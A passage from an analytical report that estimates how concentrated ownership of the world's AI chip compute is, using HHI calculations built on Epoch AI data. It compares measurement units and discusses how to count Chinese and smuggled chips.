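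A more useful bound comes from asking how large the largest hidden owner could plausibly be. Suppose that the residual has a total share $r$ and that no single holder in it has a share above $m$. Write $h_j$ for the hidden holders' shares. Each square is $h_j \times h_j$, and replacing one of the two factors with $m$ can only make it larger, so

$$\sum_j h_j^2 \;\le\; m \sum_j h_j \;=\; m \times r$$

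Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, after the five hyperscalers. If so, no owner in the residual has more than CoreWeave's 4.23 percent. The residual is 16.6 percent of the stock, so it would add the most to the HHI if it consisted of three companies as big as CoreWeave and a fourth with the remaining 0.79 million H100e. Together they would add 69 points.

| Assumption about the residual | Points added | HHI | Effective number | Top-four share |
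|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny holders | 0 | 1,248 | 8.0 | 65.9% |
| Holders the size of Tesla (0.12 million H100e) | 10 | 1,258 | 7.9 | 65.9% |
| No holder larger than CoreWeave | up to 69 | up to 1,317 | at least 7.6 | 65.9% |
| One holder | 276 | 1,524 | 6.6 | 71.0% |

The cap lowers the HHI so much because most of the 276 points in the last row come from assigning the whole residual to one company. Splitting the residual into four pieces removes three-quarters of those points, and this doesn't require knowing who owns each piece.

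As evidence for the cap, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. CoreWeave is describing its own market position here, but the claim is consistent with Epoch AI's review of the other large neoclouds, in which Epoch found that the revenues of Lambda and Nebius are small fractions of CoreWeave's. If the estimate is right, those 15 companies have less than 0.85 million H100e combined, and at least 2.5 million must belong to other owners.

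Some of it belongs to the "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for Oracle's purchases imply that Nvidia sold close to 7 million H100e in the first three quarters of that year, and 15 percent of that is about 1 million. A single buyer with most of that 1 million would exceed the cap. But Nvidia says the demand came mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, and with the total spread over five countries, any one of them is unlikely to have a holder of CoreWeave's size. The most likely exception would be a large cloud company in Asia or the Middle East, which CoreWeave's comparison doesn't cover.

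Epoch AI knows of no large clusters that Nvidia owns, though Nvidia might seem a likely hidden owner because it develops AI models and runs a cloud service. Epoch AI reports that this service runs on capacity rented from Oracle and neoclouds. Its ownership figures also exclude Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's disclosure for the quarter ending January 2026 limits how far the cap can be wrong. Epoch AI takes the five companies in it, which include Oracle, to be Nvidia's five largest customers. If so, no hidden buyer bought more than Oracle did that quarter. If the cap were Oracle's holding of 1.05 million H100e instead of CoreWeave's holding, the residual could add at most 83 points to the HHI, and even a cap of twice CoreWeave's holding would raise that maximum to only 138.

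All of these bounds assume that the residual contains no chips owned by companies already in the table. If it does, the effect on the HHI depends on which company owns them. Reassigning one percentage point of the world's compute from many tiny holders to Google would add about 51 points, and reassigning it to CoreWeave would add 9. If some of Google's chips are in the residual, the error is in the estimate of Google's holdings, and information about neoclouds would not reveal it.

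The residual matters far more in the denominator. If shares are calculated among the seven named firms alone, whose holdings add up to 15.69 million H100e, every share grows by a factor of 20.1 / 15.69, or 1.28. The HHI grows by the square of that, to about 2,050, which is well inside the "highly concentrated" range. The five hyperscalers alone would give about 2,420. Both results are this high only because they exclude more than a fifth of the world's compute, so an index is hard to interpret unless its total is stated.

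### How the top-four share limits the HHI

Reports on AI compute often give the combined share of a few companies without the individual shares. A combined share still fixes a minimum for the HHI. Write $K$ for the top-four share in percent. The average share of the four is $K/4$, and the sum of their squares splits, as any HHI does, into an equal-shares part and an inequality part:

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 = \frac{K^2}{4} + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(s_i - \frac{K}{4}\right)^2$$

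The second part is zero when the four are equal and positive otherwise. Everyone below fourth place adds something too, but this can be as close to zero as one likes if they are small enough. Therefore

$$HHI \ge \frac{K^2}{4}$$

With a top-four share of 65.9 percent, the HHI can't be below 1,085. The actual index is 163 points higher. Of those points, 111 come from unequal shares among the top four, mostly because of Google's lead, and 53 come from Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

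The ceiling is much further away, at about 4,340 (65.9 squared). The HHI would come close to it if one company had nearly all of the 65.9 percent and every other company were tiny. A top-four share of 66 percent could therefore mean four large companies of equal size, or one company that owns nearly two-thirds of the world's compute. The top-four share alone guarantees an HHI above 1,800 only if it is at least 85 percent, since 85 squared divided by 4 is 1,806.

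The two measures can also react differently to the same event. Suppose one company adds half a million H100e and nobody else buys anything.

| Who adds 0.5 million H100e | HHI | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | 1,248 | 65.9% |
| Google | 1,311 | 66.7% |
| Meta | 1,248 | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 1,219 | 64.3% |

The top-four share rises equally whether Google or Meta does the buying. The HHI rises by 63 points in Google's case and stays where it was in Meta's. A holder's purchases do two things to the HHI: they raise its own share and shrink all the others. Which effect wins depends on the size of the buyer. If holder $i$ adds a small amount of compute, the rate at which the index changes is

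$$\frac{d\,HHI}{d c_i} = \frac{2}{C}\left(100\, s_i - HHI\right)$$

An owner's growth raises the HHI when its share exceeds the HHI divided by 100, which at the baseline is 12.5 percent of the world's compute. Google and Microsoft are above this threshold, so their growth concentrates the stock. Amazon is almost exactly at it. Meta is slightly below, so its purchase first lowers the index a little and then, as its share passes the threshold, brings it back up. Growth at Oracle or any smaller owner makes the stock less concentrated.

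### Published indices and what they measure

Nobody appears to have published an HHI of the AI chip stock itself, and the closest published indices measure something else. Epoch AI's data could be used to calculate this HHI, but Epoch AI reports only shares.

| Index | What the shares are shares of | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Computing capacity owned, end of 2025 | 1,248 | 8.0 |
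| Akimitsu, cloud | Cloud infrastructure revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud computing, which uses market shares from the firm Synergy Research Group, is the closest in subject to AI compute. Akimitsu gives it the weakest of four confidence labels, "proxy", meaning a substitute with a stated gap. The other labels are "measured" (a primary count or official statistic), "derived" (a calculation from measured parts) and "modeled" (a documented estimate).

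The similarity between the cloud-revenue HHI of 1,410 and the chip-stock HHI of 1,248 is largely a coincidence, so the cloud figure is weak evidence for the chip estimate. The three largest cloud companies have 63 percent of cloud revenue in Akimitsu's data. Three equal firms with that combined share would produce an HHI of 63 squared divided by 3, or 1,323, which leaves only 87 points for differences among the three and for any smaller companies in the sum. In the chip estimates, the same three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have 54 percent of the stock and contribute 1,063 points. Meta adds another 132, though it has no cloud business. Cloud revenue also includes much ordinary computing, such as storage and web hosting, that involves no AI chips.

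Akimitsu's cloud index may understate concentration by more than the baseline does. Both leave out the squared shares of the companies in the residual, and those companies may account for up to 37 percent of cloud revenue, compared with 17 percent of the chip stock. If no cloud company outside the top three had more than 5 percent of the market, including the squares could add as much as 185 points (5 × 37), which would still leave the index below 1,800.

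Akimitsu also reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, but doesn't calculate an HHI for that market. That firm's share alone would contribute 86 squared, or about 7,400 points. This market's concentration can differ greatly from the baseline, which measures concentration among chip holders, because a near-monopolist may sell to many buyers. Google adds to the difference because it is the largest holder and three-quarters of its compute consists of its own chips.

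Network World's article on Epoch AI's data cites a broader measure of capacity, though not an HHI. Synergy estimates that hyperscale operators have 48 percent of all data-centre capacity worldwide and forecasts that the share will reach 67 percent by 2031. This measure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. If the five US hyperscalers are among Synergy's operators, they have at most 48 percent of general capacity, compared with 71 percent of AI compute. Specialised AI hardware would then be noticeably more concentrated than data centres as a whole.

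*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower HHI for the AI compute and hardware part of its network, which has 740 companies. The HHI is 0.054 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 540 points, with an effective number of 18.4. To build the network, an automated system searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 developers of AI models, and a language model extracted the business relationships described in them. The data cover more than 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026.

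A company's share in this index is its share of reported relationships. If several articles describe the same kind of relationship between the same two companies in one month, it counts once. Relationships aren't weighted by size, so an order for a few hundred chips counts as much as an order for a few hundred thousand. As a result, a company that announces many small partnerships gets a larger share than one that fills its data centres with little publicity.

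The ranking of companies in the compute part of the network reflects this. Cen and colleagues sorted the companies into clusters that deal mostly with one another, then counted each company's links to other clusters. Nvidia came first with 165, followed by AMD with 48 and Microsoft and Google with 46 each. OpenAI had 28 and Meta had 26, even though Meta owns about 2.3 million H100e and OpenAI owns very few chips.

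Cen and colleagues say that the number of relationships does not measure market strength, and that weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher HHI. Their scale also makes the figure look low. By their definition, equal companies would score 1 divided by the number of companies, which means that the shares add up to 1. But every relationship has two ends and each company can occupy only one of them, so even a monopolist that took part in every relationship would have a share of only one half. If it had very many small customers, the HHI would be about 0.25, or 2,500 points instead of the usual 10,000 for a monopoly.

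## Which unit should compute be counted in?

The best general unit for an index of AI compute is peak 8-bit operations per second, which H100-equivalents measure. Other units would change the HHI from its baseline of 1,248 to anywhere between about 870 and about 1,550, and some would rank Microsoft ahead of Google.

### Operations per second and precision

Chip makers publish how many floating-point operations (FLOP) each chip can do per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. The published figure is a peak that real programs never quite reach, because it assumes that every arithmetic circuit on the chip is busy in every clock cycle.

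Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. Using fewer bits loses some accuracy, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, and shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move. Most AI chips do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, usually double the "dense" one, which applies only if half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. A speed quoted without its precision and sparsity can easily be off by a factor of two or four.

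Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speeds, and an H100's is 1,979 trillion operations per second. If a holder has $n_k$ chips of type $k$, each with a peak speed of $F_k$, its compute in H100e is

$$c_i = \sum_k n_k \times \frac{F_k}{F_{H100}}$$

Counting in H100e expresses peak FLOP/s on a more convenient scale. Every holder's total and the world total are divided by the H100's speed, so that speed cancels out of every share. The baseline's 20.1 million H100e are about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, and either unit gives the same index. A different measure changes shares only if it changes how chips compare with one another.

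Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit speeds changes very little, because nearly every chip is half as fast at 16 bits. Nvidia's H20, a weakened version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has about 0.15 of an H100's speed at both precisions. The exceptions are chips that run no faster with shorter numbers. Google lists the same speed for its TPU v4 at both precisions, 275 trillion operations per second, so the chip counts as 0.14 H100e in 8-bit operations but would count as 0.28 in 16-bit ones.

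Epoch AI treats chips with no 8-bit mode similarly. It divides their 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip that matched an H100 at 16 bits would count as half an H100e. This is fair for work that runs well in 8 bits but undercounts the chips for other work. The effect on the index is small because such chips are old and slow. Even counting the roughly 260,000 TPU v4s in Epoch AI's sales table double would add less than 1 percent to Google's compute and about 4 points to the HHI.

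### Four-bit speeds favour Nvidia's newest chips

Counting in 4-bit operations changes how chips compare, because only some chips have circuits for them. Nvidia rates a GB200, the most common early Blackwell, at 10,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, twice its 8-bit speed. Its successor, the GB300, reaches 15,000 trillion, three times its 8-bit speed. A Hopper has no 4-bit mode, so it runs 4-bit work no faster than 8-bit work. A GB300 therefore equals 2.5 H100s in 8-bit operations and 7.6 in 4-bit operations. The think tank IFP also finds Blackwells substantially more powerful than Hoppers in 4-bit operations, in a comparison of chips central to US export controls.

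In a rough recalculation of the baseline, companies that rely mainly on Nvidia would gain share. By October 2025, Hoppers and older chips made up about 42 percent of the Nvidia compute sold outside China, B200s (which Epoch AI counts together with GB200s) 37 percent and B300s 21 percent. Multiplying these shares by 1, 2 and 3 respectively and adding the results gives a factor of 1.8 for Nvidia compute, and the Blackwell-heavy sales of the last two months of the year raise it to about 1.9. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2s and most AMD chips get no increase. Microsoft, which relies mainly on Nvidia, would match or slightly exceed Google, and each would hold about a fifth of the world total. The HHI would be about 1,120 and the top-four share 63 percent.

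Those figures overstate the advantage for any owner that mostly trains models, since developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished ones.

### When memory matters more than arithmetic

The H20 rates poorly when measured in H100e, but it has more memory bandwidth than an H100, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits. It matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token.

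A simplified calculation shows when this is the bottleneck. Take a model with $W$ parameters stored in 8 bits, or one byte, each. Reading them once takes $W/B$ seconds on a chip with bandwidth $B$. If the chip is answering $b$ requests together, one reading serves them all, but each request needs about two operations per parameter, so the arithmetic takes $2Wb/F$ seconds at speed $F$. The two times are equal when

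$$b = \frac{F}{2B}$$

For an H100 this is 1,979 / (2 × 3.35), or about 295 requests. For an H20 it is 296 / (2 × 4.0), or 37. With fewer than 37 requests at once, memory bandwidth limits both chips and the H20 is 19 percent faster. At 100 requests, arithmetic speed limits the H20, which produces only 44 percent as many tokens as the H100. Beyond 295, arithmetic speed limits both chips and the H20 falls to 15 percent, its value in H100e. The calculation leaves out the record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read from memory. Including it would favour the H20 further in long conversations.

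An H20 can be worth from 0.15 to about 1.2 H100s, depending on the job. The 1.5 million Nvidia H20s in Epoch AI's sales table come to 0.22 million H100e by 8-bit speed, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s.

Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In November 2026 it introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on this index over one year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have therefore improved more at serving agents than their 8-bit speeds suggest, and an index based on serving would probably give more weight to owners who bought chips most recently.

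### What a gigawatt contains

Companies often describe their data centres in megawatts or gigawatts without saying how many chips are inside. Power is therefore sometimes the only measure available, but the term can refer to at least four different quantities.

Chip power is the sum of the chips' thermal design power (TDP), which is roughly the most power each chip draws under sustained load. Server power adds the ordinary processors, fans and other parts of the machines that hold the chips. IT power adds the remaining computing equipment, such as network switches and storage. Building power adds cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of building power to IT power.

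An H100 chip accounts for 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that including the rest of the server raises this to 1,275 watts per chip, and that other equipment adds 14 percent, for about 1,454 watts of IT power. The total for the whole data centre is less certain. US data centres specialising in AI had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, which would bring the total to about 1,660 watts. But Epoch AI's data on 99 large AI sites show 20.4 gigawatts (GW) of building capacity for 15.7 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.3, which would bring it to about 1,890 watts. The second ratio may be better for measuring installed capacity because it is based on the sites' peak power draw, when cooling needs are highest.

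Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice the TDP of its chips. With a PUE of 1.14, the ratio is 2.4 for an H100, almost exactly 2 for a GB200 and 1.8 for a GB300. Newer Nvidia servers have more chip power relative to the surrounding equipment.

Epoch AI's older and newer methods differ in one of these steps. The newer method adds 14 percent for IT equipment outside the server, which the older method leaves out. The older method, given in the documentation of Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, multiplies chip power by 1.82 and then by the PUE. For an H100 that gives 1,452 watts for the whole building, almost the same as the newer method gives for IT equipment alone. CoreWeave's disclosures work out at 1,472 watts per chip, which supports the newer method if the company's megawatts are IT power, as Epoch AI assumes.

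The next table shows how much the compute in a "gigawatt" can vary when nothing else is specified. It uses Epoch AI's figures for IT power per chip, except for TPUv7, where it multiplies chip power by 1.7. It assumes that the building draws 1.3 times the IT power.

| Millions of H100e in one gigawatt of | Chip power | IT power | Building power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Trainium2 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
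| GB200 | 2.11 | 1.21 | 0.93 |
| TPUv7 | 2.43 | 1.43 | 1.10 |

The figures in opposite corners of the table differ by more than a factor of four. Companies usually seem to mean IT power when they quote gigawatts. When Broadcom's chief executive said it would supply 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, Epoch AI interpreted this as IT power and estimated about 600,000 chips. OpenAI has disclosed that it used about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that this is also IT power, partly because any other reading would leave OpenAI with surprisingly little compute, just over a million H100e.

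None of these figures measures electricity consumption. Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### The baseline in chip power

An index can use any of the four kinds of power, as long as it uses the same kind for every owner. A multiplier that applies to every owner cancels out of the shares, just as the H100's speed does. Differences between owners in efficiency, measured in watts per H100e, do change the shares.

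| Chip | Chip power (watts) | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 410 |
| TPUv7 | 960 | 2.33 | 412 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 475 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 554 |
| H100 and H200 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Trainium2 | 500 | 0.66 | 760 |
| TPU v5e | 225 | 0.20 | 1,130 |
| H20 | 400 | 0.15 | 2,670 |

Google's share would not fall much if power replaced H100e as the unit. Its two newest chips are the most efficient in the table, but it still has about 3 million chips of the older v5 generation. In Epoch AI's sales table, which runs to early November 2025 for TPUs, the v5 chips provide a quarter of all TPU compute and use 46 percent of TPU power. When the table is extended to the end of the year with the models then on sale, TPUs average about 585 watts per H100e and Nvidia chips outside China average about 590. Epoch AI also finds the two fleets similar in efficiency.

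The recalculation below uses 590 watts per H100e for all Nvidia and AMD chips outside China, and 760 for the half of Amazon's compute that comes from its own chips. Chinese owners' chips average about 1,310 watts, because most of their official Nvidia compute is in H20s and Huawei's chips need roughly 900 to 1,200 watts.

| Holder | Chip power (GW) | Share of power (percent) | Share of H100e (percent) |
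|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.92 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| Microsoft | 2.04 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Amazon | 1.69 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Meta | 1.36 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| CoreWeave | 0.50 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 0.32 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Chinese owners | 1.40 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Residual | 1.97 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| **World** | **12.8** | **100** | **100** |

The HHI falls to about 1,100 and the top-four share to 62.5 percent. Amazon is the only named firm that gains. Chinese owners gain the most, and the doubling of their share accounts for the whole fall in the index. If their chips needed 590 watts per H100e like everyone else's, the HHI would be within about a point of the baseline's 1,248, with Amazon's gain offsetting the small losses elsewhere.

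The world total is plausible. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the chips it tracked would draw over 10 GW before server and building overheads, and its data ended two months before the end of the year. The individual figures are rougher because each Nvidia customer bought a slightly different mix of generations, and the sales table has no power rating for Amazon's older chips, which the calculation treats as Trainium2s. The table's 540 watts for the TPU v5p may also be an estimate, since Epoch AI found no published TDP for that chip in an earlier project. The ownership dataset includes Epoch AI's own power estimates, which would allow a more exact calculation.

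Mixing definitions distorts the results far more than any of the above. If someone used building power for Google, which is twice its chip power, and left everyone else's figures unchanged, Google's share would rise to 37 percent and the HHI to about 1,760.

### Counting chips or dollars

Counting chips is the simplest method and probably the worst. Google has nearly 7 million chips, about a third of the world's total, and the HHI by chip count rises to about 1,550. But 2.4 million of Google's chips are TPU v5es, each with a fifth of an H100's speed. Google chose to build many small chips where Nvidia builds fewer large ones, so a chip count overstates Google's share of compute.

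Counting compute in dollars has the opposite effect. At the prices in Epoch AI's sales table, an H100e of Nvidia compute outside China cost about $19,300 on average, and an H100e of TPU compute about $6,500. Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin by designing its own chips, though it pays Broadcom's. Amazon's Trainium2 costs slightly less, at about $6,100 per H100e, based on an estimate cited by Epoch AI of about $4,000 per chip. In dollars, Microsoft has the largest share at 19 percent, Google's share drops to 14 percent, and the HHI is about 870, below the US agencies' range for moderate concentration.

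| Unit | HHI | Top-four share | Largest holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e (baseline) | 1,248 | 66% | Google, 25% |
| 4-bit operations | about 1,120 | 63% | Microsoft and Google, about 20% each |
| Chip power | about 1,100 | 62% | Google, 23% |
| Number of chips | about 1,550 | 66% | Google, 34% |
| Purchase price | about 870 | 55% | Microsoft, 19% |

Only the first row comes directly from the baseline. The others are approximate because they assume that all of Nvidia's customers outside China bought the same mix of chips. All rows leave out the squared shares of Chinese and undisclosed owners. Purchase price is the right unit for asking who has the most money at stake, but it is a misleading measure of capacity because it understates the share of buyers who get more compute per dollar.

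### Rated speed and real performance

An objection to H100e is that it relies on chips' rated speeds, which they may not reach when training a model. Poor software can leave circuits idle, as can slow links between chips, especially in a large training run, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI warns that an H100e from an AMD chip may be more or less useful than one from a TPU or a Blackwell, depending on the task, and gives a similar caution about Huawei's rated speeds.

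This affects an index less than a total. If every owner gets 40 percent of its chips' rated speed, the world has much less usable compute than 20.1 million H100e, but the owners' shares are the same. The index changes only if some owners get a larger fraction of their chips' rated speed than others. Suppose that TPUs achieve a fifth more of their rated speed than other chips do, because Google designs the chips, the networks and much of the software together. Google's share then rises to 27.5 percent and the HHI to about 1,345. If TPUs instead achieve a fifth less, the HHI is about 1,160. Either change is bigger than the effect of moving from 8-bit to 16-bit speeds, and there is no public measurement across whole fleets to establish which is closer to the truth.

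Compute totals also depend on whether idle chips are counted. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was running (90% interval 55 to 88 percent), compared with 74 percent of Meta's (62 to 91 percent). Most of the rest was waiting to be installed. Because the two percentages are close, counting only running chips would barely change how Google and Meta compare.

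### Choosing by purpose

For training, peak 8-bit or 16-bit speed is the natural choice, because arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. For serving models, an index should give weight to memory, and to 4-bit speed where developers use it. A single number for both purposes has to compromise. H100e is practical because anyone can calculate it from published specifications. Epoch AI's inference index suits serving better, but it requires assumptions about which models people run, how long their conversations are and how many requests each chip handles at once.

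Power is most useful where companies disclose little. A company may keep its chip purchases secret but still tell investors how many megawatts it has, and its larger sites are hard to hide. However, converting power to compute introduces a wide margin of error. From OpenAI's 1.9 GW, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million to allow for uncertainty about what the gigawatt figure means, the equipment around the chips and the mix of chip generations. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, so the method can work. The conversion also requires a date for the chips, because computing per watt has been improving by about 26 percent a year in Epoch AI's data. Assuming the same efficiency for every company would overstate the compute of those with old chips and understate that of those with new ones.

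## Should Chinese and government chips be included?

A global index should include both Chinese and government chips. Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the baseline stock through official channels and perhaps another 3 percent through smuggling. Depending on how they are counted, the HHI ranges from about 1,250 to 1,500. Treating each country as a single holder measures concentration among countries instead, and gives an index above 6,000. Public evidence suggests that governments own little of the stock directly.

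### What Chinese companies own

The baseline includes 1.07 million H100e for Chinese owners, about as much as Oracle holds. This covers official purchases from Nvidia and AMD plus everything Huawei made. Epoch AI's median estimate for the Nvidia chips is 400,000 H100e, and slightly over half of that is H20s. AMD sold $390 million worth of its Chinese-market chip in 2025, which at $12,000 each is only about 32,500 chips. Most of the other 0.67 million H100e must therefore be Huawei's Ascend chips, which means Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, at least by rated speed.

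Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group, because it has no breakdown by buyer and no evidence of large sales abroad. Buyers in most other countries can get better chips from US designers, and the US government has warned that Ascend users may face "substantial criminal and administrative penalties". Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it produced, which it acknowledges may be wrong.

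Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites SemiAnalysis figures of 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and a projected 805,000 in 2025. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that China could produce at most 200,000. The estimates may differ because Kessler meant only what Chinese factories can make, while SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC.

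If the SemiAnalysis shipments account for most of the 0.67 million H100e, each Ascend is worth about half an H100. Cutting the 2025 figure from 805,000 to 200,000 would then remove about 0.3 million H100e from China's holding and from the world total, and the HHI would rise by about 40 points because everyone else's share would grow. The estimate of China's holding could also be too low, because the ownership estimates leave out Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI has since added to its sales data. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate the country's AI servers.

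### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

The official figures exclude chips that reached China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at 660,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of the same flow, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips sold in China.

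The estimate of diverted chips starts from indictments and investigative journalism, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, went missing or went to China. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, are unaccounted for.

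Epoch AI then makes two adjustments, one for allegations that are false or chips that never arrived, and another for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form,

$$\text{smuggled compute} = \frac{A \times q}{d}$$

where $A$ is the alleged compute, $q$ the fraction of it that really reached China, and $d$ the fraction of all smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's median for $d$ is 25 percent, and its median result is about 530,000 H100e. Working backwards, $q$ must be roughly 0.47. With the same $q$, a detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million H100e and a rate of 80 percent about 170,000. The model's own 90% interval for this estimate is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone produces most of the spread. The evidence for that rate is thin. Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), crimes that resemble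 chip smuggling only loosely.

The estimate from the buyers' end multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It starts from work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, which found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US had cut off H20 sales and the *Financial Times* reported over $1 billion of black-market trade. After adding chips for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, the median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3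 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. This makes the final interval look more precise than the evidence justifies. High and low draws partly cancel, as they do in the company totals, so the lower bound of 290,000 is above both of the original lower bounds. The two methods share some cases, whereas averaging would be fair if their errors were unrelated. There is also only one true quantity, which could lie near either end of either range.

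ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a similar estimate of 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million). This is weak confirmation because it also builds on the CNAS work. Trade records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of compute to dollars in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e passing through one country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

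### Four ways to count China

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because the total comes from Nvidia's revenue and Nvidia booked revenue on each of them. Counting them as China's therefore means subtracting them from another owner's holding. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI kept what they bought, since most smuggled chips seem to pass through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so the smuggled chips are subtracted from the residual. At the median estimate, a fifth of the residual's 3.34 million H100e is in China, and at the upper bound nearly half is.

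On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) cut around 1 million H100e from the residual category, "Other", and from the world total because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. With the uncorrected total, the hyperscalers would hold about 68 percent of the stock, which may explain the "two-thirds" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

With the total fixed at 20.1 million H100e, treating China as one holder with $x$ million smuggled H100e adds

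$$\left(100 \times \frac{1.07 + x}{20.1}\right)^2$$

points to the baseline. Leaving China out instead divides every holding by 20.1 − 1.07 = 19.03 million, which multiplies the HHI by (20.1 / 19.03)², or 1.116.

| Treatment of Chinese chips | HHI | Top-four share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the total | 1,392 | 69.6% |
| Split among many companies (baseline) | 1,248 | 65.9% |
| One holder, official chips only | 1,276 | 65.9% |
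| One holder, with 0.29 million smuggled | 1,294 | 65.9% |
| One holder, with 0.66 million smuggled | 1,322 | 65.9% |
| One holder, with 1.6 million smuggled | 1,424 | 67.7% |

In the last row China owns 2.67 million H100e. That would make it the third-largest holder, ahead of Amazon, and push Meta out of the top four.

Wrongly adding the smuggled chips to the total would lead to the opposite conclusion about their effect. The extra 1.6 million H100e would shrink every American holder's share, and the HHI would be about 1,220, below the baseline, even with China counted as one holder.

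Leaving China out raises the index more than counting it as one holder does, unless smuggling was near the top of its range. A calculation that leaves out the official chips should also leave out the smuggled ones. Removing both, with smuggled chips at the median estimate of 0.66 million, gives an HHI of about 1,490 and a top-four share of 72 percent.

### One state or many companies?

An index that leaves out China shouldn't be called global, but there is a good reason to compute one separately. The best argument for leaving China out is that its chips don't substitute for anyone else's. Akimitsu argues that a concentration figure is informative when the market's boundary falls where substitution is hard, and for AI chips that is arguably the Chinese border. US rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei's chips hardly sell elsewhere. The separation is incomplete, however, because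 Chinese companies can rent US chips abroad.

Treating China's compute as split among many companies matches how the chips are held, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy separately and compete with one another. The exact number of companies has little effect on the HHI. Four equal owners would add 7 points in total, and a company with half of China's official compute would add 7 points by itself.

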